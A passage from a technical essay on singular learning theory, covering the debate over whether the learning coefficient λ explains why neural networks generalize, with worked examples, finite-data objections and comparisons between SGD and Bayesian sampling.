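Suppose the target is the constant 1. The first term is (θ₁ − 1)², with λ = 1/2. The other four are squared products such as (θ₂θ₃)², and each also has λ = 1/2, like the (ab)² loss of the one-neuron network. The total is 5/2. If the target is x⁴, the first four coefficients must be zero, and they contribute 4 × 1/2. The last product must equal 1. Near any solution, a small change in any of its factors changes the product proportionally, so its squared error behaves like an ordinary square and contributes another 1/2.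 The total is again 5/2, and both functions leave ten of the 15 dimensions free.

Only the multiplicity m differs between the constant and x⁴. The squared product of k parameters has m = k if the target is zero. When terms are added, the total m is 1 plus the sum of each term's m − 1. For the constant, m = 1 + (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 11. For x⁴, m = 1 + (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 0) = 7. A larger m slightly lowers the free energy, so this correction favors the constant.

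Skalse's learner, though, has only one data point, and its loss is (f(1) − 1)². Changing θ₁ always changes f(1) by the same amount, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every solution, whichever polynomial it computes. The leading terms of the free energy formula therefore don't rank the solutions.

The learner does have a preference, which comes from the volume along the set of solutions. Suppose each parameter is initially distributed uniformly between −2 and 2. Among the settings that fit the point, those whose coefficients all lie within 0.1 of the constant's occupy about 17 times as much volume as those equally close to the coefficients of x⁴. At a distance of 0.01, the ratio is about 51. Because a product of five numbers is near zero much more often than near one, this learner leans toward the simplest function, the opposite of what Skalse says.

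### A model that prefers the complicated function

A smaller model does what Skalse wanted:

f(x) = u³ + vx²

If the target is the constant 1, the best setting is u = 1 and v = 0. Near that setting, u³ changes in proportion to the change in u, so the excess loss behaves like a sum of two squares and λ = 1. If the target is x², the best setting is u = 0 and v = 1. The error in the first coefficient is then u³, and its square, u⁶, stays below ε on an interval whose length scales as ε^(1/6). That term contributes 1/6 to λ and v contributes 1/2, so λ = 2/3, which is smaller than the λ for the constant even though x² is the more complicated function.

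This model meets Watanabe's conditions because its loss is analytic, it can represent both targets exactly, and we can keep the parameters in a bounded region under a flat prior. The λ/n law then gives an excess loss of 1/n for the constant and 2/(3n) for x². In the large-sample limit, the learner therefore needs 1.5 times as many examples to learn the constant as well as it learns x².

Cubing the other parameter instead gives f(x) = u + v³x². In this model, the constant function has λ = 2/3 and x² has λ = 1. The two models can express the same functions if their parameters range widely enough, but they rank the constant function and x² in opposite orders. Unlike a neural network, the first model has no redundant parameters, but replacing u with a product of two parameters would add some without changing either λ.

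So Skalse's general point still holds, even though the original example fails. A small λ doesn't imply a simple function unless we know something about the parameter-function map.

Murfet accepts this and says that λ measures a different kind of complexity. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information it takes to specify a program from scratch, while λ measures how much more it takes to refine a parameter setting that is already nearly right. Since volume shrinks as ε^λ, halving the permitted excess loss ε takes about λ more bits. In the first cubic model, that is one bit near the constant and two-thirds of a bit near x². In another exchange, Murfet wrote that the link between short descriptions and low free energy is a property of regular models, and neural networks are not regular.

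### Why networks can generalize and why they do

Murfet's main reply separates two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than seem necessary can generalize at all, when a score such as the BIC would rule it out. The second is why neural networks, among such models, generalize well on the data people give them.

He thinks SLT comes close to answering the first question, since its penalty depends on λ instead of the parameter count. He adds that this requires the large-sample limit to be relevant in practice, the Bayesian learner's error to resemble the test error of a network trained by SGD, and relatively finite variance to hold. Skalse readily granted the first question but didn't find it very mysterious. An ideal Bayesian would give some prior probability to every computable model, so having many parameters is no objection in itself.

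On the second question, Murfet says SLT is far from an answer. Any answer has to use a fact about neural networks that doesn't hold for all singular models. When he wrote, the theory had few such facts: values of λ for tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and forthcoming results by the mathematician Miki Aoyagi on deep linear networks, whose λ stays bounded as the depth goes to infinity. Nobody could say what separates neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural". Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

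Vinayak Pathak, in *All of Vinayak Pathak's Comments + Replies*, pointed to the same gap by asking whether the bias toward simpler solutions is a property of neural networks or of Bayesian learning. Jesse Hoogland answered that it is a property of singular models, including neural networks, in the Bayesian setting. But the cubic model is also singular, and it learns x² more easily than a constant.

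Some of the dispute was about presentation. Hoogland's introductory post had treated complex singularities, fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalization as equivalent. Another introduction, by Liam Carroll, was titled *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*. Murfet defended the technical content of both, but said he had met people who believed SLT had settled the question in Carroll's title, and he accepted that the messaging was partly to blame. He wrote that, for now, he saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure rather than in solving the generalization puzzle.

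The broad claim that SLT explains why neural networks generalize as well as they do has persisted. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland said only that SLT answers "some questions" about this, but the summary of his 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, makes the broad claim without qualification.

### Degeneracy at the simpler functions

Hoogland replied that the polynomial example has the wrong kind of symmetry. Doubling θ₂ and halving θ₃ leaves the function unchanged at essentially every parameter setting, so this symmetry, like the scaling of ReLU neurons, can't favor one function over another. The equal values of λ support this, and the differences in m arise only where a product is zero.

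Hoogland gave an example of a freedom that exists only at some functions. A ReLU network with one input computes a line with bends in it. If two neighboring segments line up, the bend between them disappears from the function, but the network still has parameters that set its position. Changing those parameters can move the invisible bend along the straight stretch, as far as the next bend, without changing the function. A function with fewer visible bends leaves more of this freedom, so in this case simpler functions do have more degeneracy.

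We can calculate λ for a single tanh neuron, f(x) = b tanh(ax), with input weight a and output weight b. If the target is zero, either weight can be zero while the other takes any value, and λ = 1/2. If the target is tanh(x), the weights must both be 1 or both be −1, and λ = 1. The simpler function, zero, has the smaller λ, as Hoogland would expect.

| Model | Target | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-parameter polynomial | 1 | 5/2 | 11 |
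| 15-parameter polynomial | x⁴ | 5/2 | 7 |
| u³ + vx² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u³ + vx² | x² | 2/3 | 1 |
| u + v³x² | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| u + v³x² | x² | 1 | 1 |
| b tanh(ax) | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| b tanh(ax) | tanh(x) | 1 | 1 |

Another commenter extended the idea to width. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data and a network with four is trained on it. The spare neuron can be switched off or made to share another neuron's work, so the optimal parameters can vary more freely than if the true function needed all four neurons. For a network with two tanh neurons, λ is 2 if the target needs both and at most 3/2 if it needs only one.

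Skalse agreed that simpler functions probably do have more local degeneracy in neural networks, and called the polynomial "artificial and cherry-picked". But he said the pattern depends entirely on the parameterization, and one could build a model without it. In the cubic model, for example, the degeneracy exists only at u = 0, so it is local in Hoogland's sense, yet it makes x² easier to learn than a constant. Local degeneracy helps only if it occurs at the functions we want, and that depends on the architecture.

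Hoogland answered that simplicity is always relative to something. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language, but changing the language shifts every complexity by at most a fixed amount. He conjectured that a similar bound might relate the values of λ in different models. Skalse suspected that such a bound would be trivially true, because λ has a maximum and a minimum within any one model. The bound is informative for Kolmogorov complexity because complexities grow without limit, so a large enough difference survives any change of language. A bound on λ as wide as the whole range of λ rules nothing out, and even the small change between the two cubic models reverses a ranking.

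The argument from width also depends on an assumption. Skalse asked whether the assumption is simply that the network's bias matches the world. The commenter replied that it is only that smaller networks better match whatever generates real data. Skalse considered the two equivalent if we grant that networks favor functions that small networks can compute. The assumption is a claim about the world and doesn't follow from i.i.d. sampling and a well-behaved prior. Every account of generalization that appeals to simplicity needs some version of it.

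### The charge of restatement

Skalse grants that a small λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. But he argues that once we assume this, we no longer need SLT's machinery, because the bias of the parameter-function map already explains the result. Arguments that learning favors functions with many parameter settings go back to the 1990s. *My impression of singular learning theory* describes a version of this argument without algebraic geometry, in which the parameters are floating-point numbers and one can count the settings that compute each function.

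The cubic model u³ + vx² shows what SLT gains by tracking how fast a volume shrinks as well as how large it is. If both parameters are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the settings whose coefficients are within 0.1 of those of x² fill about 14 times as much volume as the settings equally close to the constant function. The ratio rises to 65 within 0.01 and to 300 within 0.001. The difference in λ gives how fast the ratio grows as the tolerance shrinks, which a count at a single tolerance does not. The λ/n law then turns each λ into a rate of learning.

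An exact Bayesian calculation from the parameter-function map would give the same rates because it describes the same learner, so SLT doesn't contradict the older account here. SLT adds a formula that replaces a calculation nobody could carry out for a large model, and it shows that one number from the geometry controls the leading term. This result leaves open which functions the geometry favors.

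Skalse's preferred explanation has a similar gap. As another commenter pointed out, the bound on P(f) applies to any parameter-function map that is simple to describe, including those of polynomials that generalize badly, so it doesn't show why neural networks give high probability to so many useful functions. Neural networks also don't favor every simple function. In *All of Joar Skalse's Comments + Replies*, Skalse gives the example of copying a string of bits from input to output, which takes a very short program but is very hard for a fully connected network to learn. The experiments with randomly drawn parameters are better evidence for the parameter-function account than the bound is.

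Pathak accused SLT of solving a problem older theory never had. In classical learning theory, the usual measure of a model's capacity is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. This depends only on the functions the model can express, so redundant parameters don't raise it. Hoogland conceded that the complaint about counting parameters applies to the BIC and not to VC theory.

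Skalse's polynomial illustrates Pathak's point. If we use the sign of f(x) as a yes-or-no label, the VC dimension is 5, the number of coefficients, and the ten redundant dimensions do not affect it. λ is half of 5, as it would be for a regular model with five parameters, so SLT's leading term gives no more information here than the number of coefficients.

Hoogland replied that VC theory fails for neural networks for a different reason. Its guarantee covers the worst case across the whole model, and that case is very bad for a network that can fit random labels. The standard guarantee needs examples in proportion to d/ε², where d is now the VC dimension and ε the permitted excess error. If a network can label 50,000 images in every possible way, d is at least 50,000. For an excess error of 10 percentage points, d/ε² is at least 5 million, a hundred times the number of images. Pathak agreed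 that VC theory explains modern networks poorly.

λ avoids this because it depends on the truth as well as the model. The cubic model has a VC dimension of 2 whatever the target, but its λ is 1 for the constant and 2/3 for x². In ordinary regression on a + bx², λ is 1 for both. A singular model can learn some truths faster than others at the same capacity, and a theory that looks only at the capacity cannot say which.

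Pathak saw that dependence as a weakness, because a theory of generalization should predict whether a learner will succeed. If we knew the true distribution, we would have nothing to learn, and if the theory needs samples from it, we could use those samples to test the model directly. Hoogland thought the dependence was a strength, because the same network generalizes when trained on real labels but not on random ones, and no measure that ignores the data can distinguish the two cases. He hoped that we could learn the relevant properties of the distribution from a small sample, but called this a conjecture and a deep open problem.

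The same difficulty limits the step that Murfet calls the reduction. For a single parameter setting drawn from the posterior, the expected test loss is about L + (λ + ν)/n, so asking why networks generalize on natural data becomes asking why L, λ and ν are small there. Skalse agreed that the reduction was relevant and nontrivial but thought that studying the parameter-function map would lead to an answer sooner. The reduction helps explain generalization only if we can find λ and ν without using the test loss, because otherwise we would infer a small λ from good generalization and then cite it as the cause.

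On AXRP, Filan asked Murfet what we can learn from λ about anything we cared about before hearing of SLT. Murfet answered that, given λ for two qualitatively different solutions, such as the pentagon and the hexagon, we can predict which will have the higher posterior probability. This prediction doesn't require either solution to be simple in Kolmogorov's sense, and it would be wrong if the other solution turned out to have the higher probability.

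## Checking whether the formulas hold at realistic amounts of data

Murfet's prediction about competing solutions depends on the free energy formula. When solutions fit equally well, the formula ranks them by λ only once λ log n outweighs the constant terms. Watanabe proved that this happens with enough data. Critics answer that real networks may need more data than anyone will ever have, and that whatever makes networks generalize takes effect with far less.

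### When the constant terms decide

Suppose two solutions fit the data equally well, but the one with the smaller λ has the larger constant term. If the values of λ differ by 1 and the constants by 10, the solution with the smaller λ is favored only when log n exceeds 10, which means above about 22,000 examples. Because logarithms grow slowly, a difference of 50 between the constants raises that threshold to about 5 × 10²¹ examples.

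The constant term in the free energy depends on the shape of the loss and the prior around a solution. Lin's *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning* gives the integral behind the theory as approximately C n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), so this term is −log C. For a bowl-shaped loss, each direction with curvature h adds ½ log h to the term. If one solution's curvature is 2.7 times another's in each of 100 directions, their constant terms differ by about 50. Differences this large could easily arise in a network with millions of parameters.

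But the difference in λ can grow with the network too. If it were 10 instead of 1, it would outweigh a difference of 50 in the constants at about 150 examples. The number of examples needed depends on the ratio of the two differences, so network size alone doesn't determine it.

The constants can also remove a phase transition. Liam Carroll's *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* uses the formula to explain why a less accurate solution with a smaller λ can be more probable at finite n. This requires enough data for the difference in λ log n to outweigh the constants, but not so much that the difference in loss outweighs it. In the earlier example, solution A has λ = 20, and solution B has λ = 10 and a loss 0.002 higher. Ignoring the constants, B's advantage is 10 log n − 0.002n, which peaks at about 75 when n = 5,000. If the constants favored A by more than that, B would never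 be more probable than A.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, give λ a role at a finite resolution. They count how many representative settings one needs so that every setting near the best one has almost the same losses as some representative, to within τ on each example. For τ above some threshold ρ, the count is at most

(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ)

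where C is again a constant. The number of parameters doesn't appear explicitly. But the theorem establishes only that C and ρ exist, not how large they are, so we can't use it to decide whether a million examples are enough. It also assumes that the network can represent the truth exactly.

### A loss that is almost singular

The limit can mislead even with a single parameter. Take the excess loss

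K(w) = 0.001w² + w⁴

Very close to w = 0 the first term is larger, so λ = 1/2, as for any ordinary bowl. Muta and Imaizumi prove more generally that λ is at least half the number of directions in which the loss curves at a minimum. So λ cannot be less than 1/2 here, however small the coefficient of w² is.

The two terms are equal when w² = 0.001, where the loss is 0.000002. A learner needs roughly half a million examples to detect a loss that small. With far fewer, it behaves as though the loss were w⁴, for which λ = 1/4.

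Researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near a solution and multiplying their average excess loss by nβ. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the data constrain the samples, and β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. For this loss, we can calculate the result without sampling.

| nβ | Value a perfect sampler would measure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 |
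| 10,000,000 | 0.45 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.49 |

A common choice is β = 1/log n. With a million examples, this gives nβ ≈ 72,000 and a measured value of 0.29, which is still much closer to 1/4 than to 1/2.

Using λ = 1/2, which is correct in the limit, overestimates the excess loss at 10,000 examples by a factor of almost two. Counting the curved directions gives the same wrong prediction. Ignoring the small term and treating the loss as w⁴ gives nearly the right answer, even though the loss has no such singularity. The exact limit can therefore give inaccurate predictions at realistic amounts of data, and a singularity that is only approximate can still govern learning over a wide range of n.

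The same thing happens in a network with one tanh neuron, f(x) = b tanh(ax), where λ is 1/2 if the target is zero and 1 if it is 0.001 tanh(x). With noise of variance 1, far fewer than a million examples are hardly enough to tell the two targets apart, so the network learns 0.001 tanh(x) much as it would learn zero.

### Vaintrob's objection

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob has turned this sensitivity into a general argument against applying SLT to real networks. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (Vaintrob, 2025) accepts that Watanabe's formulas eventually hold if we fix the architecture, the data source and the loss and let n grow. But real networks have very many parameters, and the theorems keep that number fixed while the data grow without limit. At finite n, the error in the formulas could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters.

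The second part of the argument is that the singularity has to be exact. Suppose we analyze a network using a simplified loss that has a singularity, but the true loss differs slightly, perhaps because the network can only approximate some smooth function. Almost any such difference removes the singularity, except for the freedom that the architecture's own symmetries create. In the limit of infinite data, the true loss has nearly the λ of a regular model, even if the simplified loss describes learning well at ordinary amounts of data.

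Vaintrob doesn't think these points are decisive. They describe the worst case, and in many complex systems the limiting behavior appears much earlier than that. We need to know when a nearby singular loss describes learning well enough. It does for 0.001w² + w⁴, but Vaintrob offers two cases where it doesn't. In one of them, a mean-field account of modular addition, the leading part of the free energy doesn't come from a singularity.

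The other case is matrix factorization. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), engineers usually leave a large weight matrix unchanged and train two thinner matrices whose product is added to it. Vaintrob studies a simpler learning problem in which the product alone must reproduce a fixed target, such as a weight matrix from a trained network. The exact Bayesian answer depends only on the target's singular values, which are the strengths of the independent components that make up a matrix. (The name has nothing to do with singular models.) If all singular values beyond some point are exactly zero, the loss has a genuine singularity. SLT then gives the right free energy once n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value.

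In trained networks, few of the values are exactly zero, and most roughly follow a power law, s_i = i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. We could set the small ones to zero and apply SLT to the matrix that remains. This works only if n is large enough for us to detect the weakest component we kept but too small for us to detect the strongest one we dropped.

With α = 0.5, 1/s_i² is i. If we keep 100 components out of 1,000, the number of examples n has to be far above 100 and far below 101, which is impossible. Together, the dropped components also make up about 31% of the sum of the squared values, so we can't ignore them. If the 101st value were 0.0001 instead of about 0.1, SLT's formulas could hold for n from well above 100 to well below 100 million.

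Vaintrob reports that the simplified matrix doesn't give the leading term of the true free energy at any n, and that even the power of n is wrong. The post omits the mathematics behind this stronger claim, although the absence of a gap is easy to verify. It also lists some reasons the result might not count against SLT. The few values that don't follow the power law could be the important ones, or factorizing one matrix could be a poor model of how a whole network learns. The second reason seems serious, since the example has no activation function and freezes every other layer.

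Vaintrob still values measurements of λ in trained networks, but thinks they describe the volume of a region at one tolerance rather than the geometry of a singularity.

### Learning the zero function

Vaintrob's follow-up post, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (2026), moves to a setting that ought to suit SLT. The network is

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x)

The network has 128 neurons, 256 parameters and no biases. The inputs come from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the target is always zero. The singularity is exact, and the loss is analytic. When all the weights are zero, the loss has zero curvature in every direction, so a theory based on the Hessian can't explain how the network learns either.

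The post gives λ as 64. If all 128 output weights are zero, the input weights can take any values, so only 128 directions are constrained, and λ is at most half that number. There is extra degeneracy where the input weights are also zero, but Vaintrob claimed it was too weak to lower λ further.

The rest of the argument concerns how much data the network needs before its behavior reflects that value. Any function the network computes is a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of curves that wiggle more as their degree k increases. The loss is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. In the post's main graph, Vaintrob plots these coefficients for random networks with input weights between −1 and 1, and they shrink very fast. The predicted law is that the squared coefficient of degree k falls roughly as

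e^(−π√k)

where the π comes from the points in the complex plane at which tanh becomes infinite. Only odd degrees appear, because tanh is an odd function.

A component that changes the loss by less than 1/n has almost no effect on a learner with n examples, so the learner responds only to degrees up to about (log n/π)². With a million examples, the limit is degree 19, and ten of the degrees up to 19 are odd. Each component adds at most about 1/2 to the measured λ, so the measured λ should be 5 or less. Reaching 64 would take 128 components, the last of degree 255, and by the same formula the learner would need about 6 × 10²¹ examples to respond to them all.

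Vaintrob concludes that the network learns zero much more easily than its λ implies. If every component within reach counts fully, the measured λ grows as the square of log n and the free energy grows as the cube of log n, whereas in SLT's limit the free energy grows only in proportion to log n. Vaintrob's sampling experiment agreed with the quadratic growth, but he warned that sampling is notoriously hard to get right in this range and that the measurements could be flawed.

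The value of 64 was wrong, however. Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on SLT, pointed out in a reply that the true λ is much smaller. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, had proved a formula that covers tanh networks with one input. For the zero function and H neurons it reduces to

λ = (H + r² + r)/(4r + 2)

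where r is the square root of H, rounded down. With H = 128, r is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65.

The extra degeneracy that Vaintrob dismissed lowers λ by a factor of eleven. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) studies the same kind of network and shows that 64 is instead the coefficient when the input weights stay frozen at random values and only the output weights learn.

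Vaintrob accepted the correction, which Watanabe had also sent by email, but maintained that the underlying problem remained. The correction greatly weakens the original argument for this network. A λ of 5.65 needs only 12 components, the last of degree 23, which by the same law requires about 3.5 million examples, fewer than many real datasets contain. The argument is stronger for much wider networks. With 10,000 neurons, λ is 50, which needs 100 components and about 2 × 10¹⁹ examples.

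These figures are only rough minimums, and Watanabe's proof hints that reaching the limit could take far more data. The proof bounds λ using the region where every input weight is smaller than n^(−t), and for 128 neurons the best choice of t is about 1/45. At a million examples, that region still includes weights as large as 0.74, and halving that size would take about 3.5 × 10¹³ times as many examples. The learner approaches the singularity extremely slowly, so Vaintrob has a point even with the right λ.

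Watanabe draws a more favorable conclusion from wide networks, that singularities lower the error even though there are more weights to train. With 100 inputs, 10,000 neurons and 100 outputs, the coefficient is at most about 13,700 if all the weights are trained and 500,000 if the input weights are frozen. But the result assumes that n is much larger than the number of neurons, and it doesn't specify how much larger.

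Gerraty also challenged Vaintrob's claim that the argument holds for any analytic activation function. In a two-layer linear network, λ stops growing once the hidden layer is wide enough, so extra neurons no longer raise the amount of data needed to reach it. Gerraty said λ is also independent of width in some ReLU networks, which would probably give a similar result. Vaintrob agreed that λ is much lower in linear networks. The exponential data requirement therefore depends on the activation function, so the tanh example can't establish it for networks in general.

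Vaintrob still expects singularities to matter in real networks, but at fairly coarse tolerances and in small parts of the network that do an identifiable job. The post compares them to symmetries in physics, which are rarely exact in large systems but still help physicists understand those systems. On this view, an approximate singularity can explain behavior that the exact limit gets wrong, as with the loss 0.001w² + w⁴.

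### Whether generalization comes first

Murfet told Skalse in 2023 that the validity of the large-sample formulas was an empirical question. The subject came up again in 2026, in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a follow-up to *Quick Paper Review*. One commenter wrote that SLT studies the case of unlimited data, the opposite of a network having more parameters than examples. This seemed to the commenter a bizarre setting for studying generalization, which is about guessing correctly from only a little data.

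Murfet replied that the description mixed up two things. SLT does refer to the average loss over the whole data source, which nobody observes, but most of its difficult mathematics deals with how the loss on a finite sample differs from that average. The examples in Watanabe's textbooks also show effects of the geometry without enormous samples.

The other issue is the expansion in n. Murfet granted that the supposedly smaller terms could outweigh the leading ones at any particular n. The same is true of the Laplace approximation, which replaces a peaked distribution with a bell curve, and of many other expansions that scientists use successfully. Murfet thinks theory alone cannot establish when such an expansion becomes accurate, so experiments are needed.

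The best experiment of this kind so far used the polygon network, and the formula correctly predicted when the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon. But that network has only 18 parameters, and Vaintrob already accepts that SLT can work for models with about 20. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) calls extending these results to deep networks with more parameters than examples an open challenge.

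The commenter then made the disagreement more precise by asking whether the terms with λ or the constants account for most of the difference in probability between functions when a Bayesian network has seen just enough examples to prefer the right one. The commenter guessed that the constants do in most reasonable cases, with more confidence for networks much larger than their datasets and most of all in the limit of infinite width, and invited Murfet to register the opposite guess. If the commenter is right, SLT's formulas could all be correct and still not explain why the network generalized.

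The commenter also disputed that only experiments can decide whether the formulas hold at realistic amounts of data, because one can also estimate the sizes of the terms or find cases simple enough to solve. Solving such cases is useful but can go wrong. The solution for the tanh network settled the value of λ only after somebody corrected it.

Another case from the exchange is a learner that keeps only the parameter settings whose outputs lie within a fixed distance of the training labels. When the network can fit the labels exactly, these settings fill a region of positive volume where the loss is zero. The volume therefore doesn't shrink as the loss tolerance falls, so λ = 0 for every function and all the differences in probability come from the constants. The commenter thought this was the most natural version of Bayesian learning in neural networks and didn't see how SLT could help with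 it. A theory of why networks generalize would have to cover this case too, although Murfet could reply that Watanabe's theorems concern a different loss.

The experiments with random networks on seven yes-or-no inputs are close to it. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the probabilities of functions in these networks span 39 orders of magnitude, which is a difference of about 90 in free energy before the network sees any data. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 examples of such functions, and log 64 is about 4.2, so λ would have to differ by more than 20 to offset a difference of 90 in the constants. Their tanh networks also generalized well or badly depending on the scale of the initial weights, which doesn't affect λ. In these small networks, at least, the evidence favors the commenter.

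## Checking whether results about Bayesian learning apply to gradient descent

The free energy formula may describe a network's posterior accurately, but engineers usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), not by sampling from the posterior. The posterior weighs every parameter setting, however far apart the settings are. SGD starts at one random setting and moves in small steps, so it can only find settings along its path.

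More training steps don't increase the sample size n either. Going through 10,000 images 100 times means computing a million per-image gradients, but the posterior for that dataset still has n = 10,000 and doesn't change during training.

SGD searches locally, so it might never enter a region that holds nearly all of the posterior's weight. If a ridge of high loss surrounds the region, SGD would have to climb over it. Random noise can carry it over, but the typical wait grows exponentially with the height of the ridge. If the wait is about e^h time units, where h is the ridge's height divided by the noise level, then doubling h from 10 to 20 raises the wait from about 22,000 units to about 485 million.

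### Sampling around one minimum

Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise that is equally strong in every direction, samples from a Bayesian posterior in the long run. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that SGD would do the same if the noise from its random batches were constant and equally strong in every direction. In neural networks, this noise generally varies and is stronger in some directions than in others.

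Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out how close SGD can get near a single minimum. If the learning rate stays constant, SGD never settles and keeps bouncing around the minimum. Along a direction with curvature h, the variance of its position is

ηC/(2Bh)

where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and C is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. The posterior's variance in the same direction is 1/(nh), so the two agree if η = 2B/(nC). With 10,000 examples, batches of 50 and C = 1, the right learning rate is 0.01.

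But a network has many directions, and a single learning rate can make SGD match the posterior only along those with the same C. In a regular model that contains the truth, C equals the curvature h at the best setting. SGD then spreads equally far in every direction, while the posterior spreads ten times as far along a direction with curvature 0.01 as along one with curvature 1. Mandt and colleagues show that rescaling the steps separately in each direction can correct this mismatch.

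Mandt and colleagues' derivation also assumes that the loss has positive curvature in every direction, which is false at the singular minima that SLT was developed to handle. If the curvature h is zero and some noise remains, the variance is infinite, because nothing pulls the parameter back. The result doesn't predict which minimum SGD will reach, and Mandt and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say anything general about the early phase of training, when SGD is still searching.

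### Comparing the functions that each method finds

One way around these problems is to compare functions instead of parameters. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so about 10^30 functions fit the training data. They trained a network with two hidden layers a million times from different random starts and counted how often SGD reached each function. They then drew a million functions from an approximate posterior and compared the counts.

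For the common functions, the probabilities under SGD and the posterior usually agreed within a factor of ten, although the average function had a probability of only 10^(−30). The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Agreement was similar, though sometimes looser, with other optimizers and on image data and movie reviews.

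Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias. But they calculated the posterior by treating the network as infinitely wide, so the calculation doesn't involve the singularities of a finite network. They also tried a kernel method that imitates gradient descent at infinite width, and its test error was 1.69%. The test errors of SGD, the posterior and the kernel method are so close that they are weak evidence about which of the other two SGD resembles.

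Agreement with the posterior would also support any other Bayesian account, including the parameter-function map. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) gives another such account, which doesn't use λ. It gives a guarantee for a procedure called guess and check, which draws random networks until one fits all the training data. The number of examples the procedure needs depends on log(1/p), where p is the probability that a random network computes the target function. If p = 10^(−30), a few hundred examples would be enough to reduce the error to about 10%.

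### Training by guessing

Guess and check also allows a direct experiment on finite networks. Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the random-guessing experiment that Wilson cites and used it to propose the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalize well take up most of the space. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found the comparison flawed because its result depended on the initial weights. They trained and guessed 2,000 small image classifiers on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the earlier study's initial weights, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3% and guessing stayed about the same.

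The initial weights used earlier were so large that the loss became tiny once the network classified every training image correctly. The gradients then nearly vanished, and SGD stopped close to the boundary between the classes. Rescaling the weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number leaves the classifications unchanged. Peleg and Hein also found that extra width helped SGD but did little for guessing, while extra depth hurt both.

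Their largest experiments used only 32 examples because guessing quickly becomes impractical with more. A random labeling matches 32 yes-or-no labels about once in four billion tries, and 600 labels from ten classes once in 10^600. Yang and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the volumes with a method from molecular physics. On larger datasets, they found that typical low-loss networks often did as well as or better than carefully optimized ones, though in one of their examples this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

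Pakman and colleagues obtained the accuracy figures given earlier from a random walk through networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights. The walk avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often, and the corrections needed to keep it moving show how many networks have each combination. As the training set grew, the networks that fit it became more alike in test accuracy, but the gap between them and networks trained by gradient methods didn't always shrink. For a deeper network on handwritten digits, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent rose from 8.3 percentage points with 300 training images to 12.6 with 600.

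These experiments test whether SGD picks typical solutions. SLT needs this to be true for its results to carry over to SGD, but its rivals could explain it equally well. The experiments don't test λ, which is zero for every network that guess and check accepts, as it was for the learner that keeps all settings close enough to the training labels, and the binary networks have no continuous volume to shrink.

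The solution with more volume isn't always the better one either. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggests that training on a small dataset never produces the better networks that a large one does because those networks occupy less volume in the small dataset's loss landscape. This fits the earlier example of solutions A and B, in which the posterior favored the solution with the higher test loss until n was large enough.

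### A case where guessing fails

The clearest theoretical result concerns matrix factorization, in which a learner must recover an unknown matrix from limited measurements by writing it as a product of other matrices. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that with linear or tanh activations, guess and check gets worse as the factors get wider. In the limit of infinite width, it predicts the unmeasured part no better than a random draw that ignores the data. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent succeeds in the linear case with two factors if it starts from very small weights.

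The entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave like independent random numbers, so the learner learns nothing about the rest of the matrix by fitting the measurements. Depth has the opposite effect in the linear case. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, where every row is a multiple of the same row. If the target also has rank one, guessing becomes nearly perfect as more factors are added. Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements agreed with both predictions.

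SLT's leading term doesn't explain why gradient descent succeeds in the wide case. With two linear factors and a width of at least ten, a random 5 × 5 product has a finite, positive probability density at every matrix. So if the loss measures all 25 entries, the volume of weights that fit a target within a given tolerance shrinks at the same rate for every target as the tolerance tightens, and λ = 25/2 whatever the rank. Gradient descent prefers low rank because, starting from small weights, it learns the strongest components first. Unlike λ, a theory of the training path predicts this preference.

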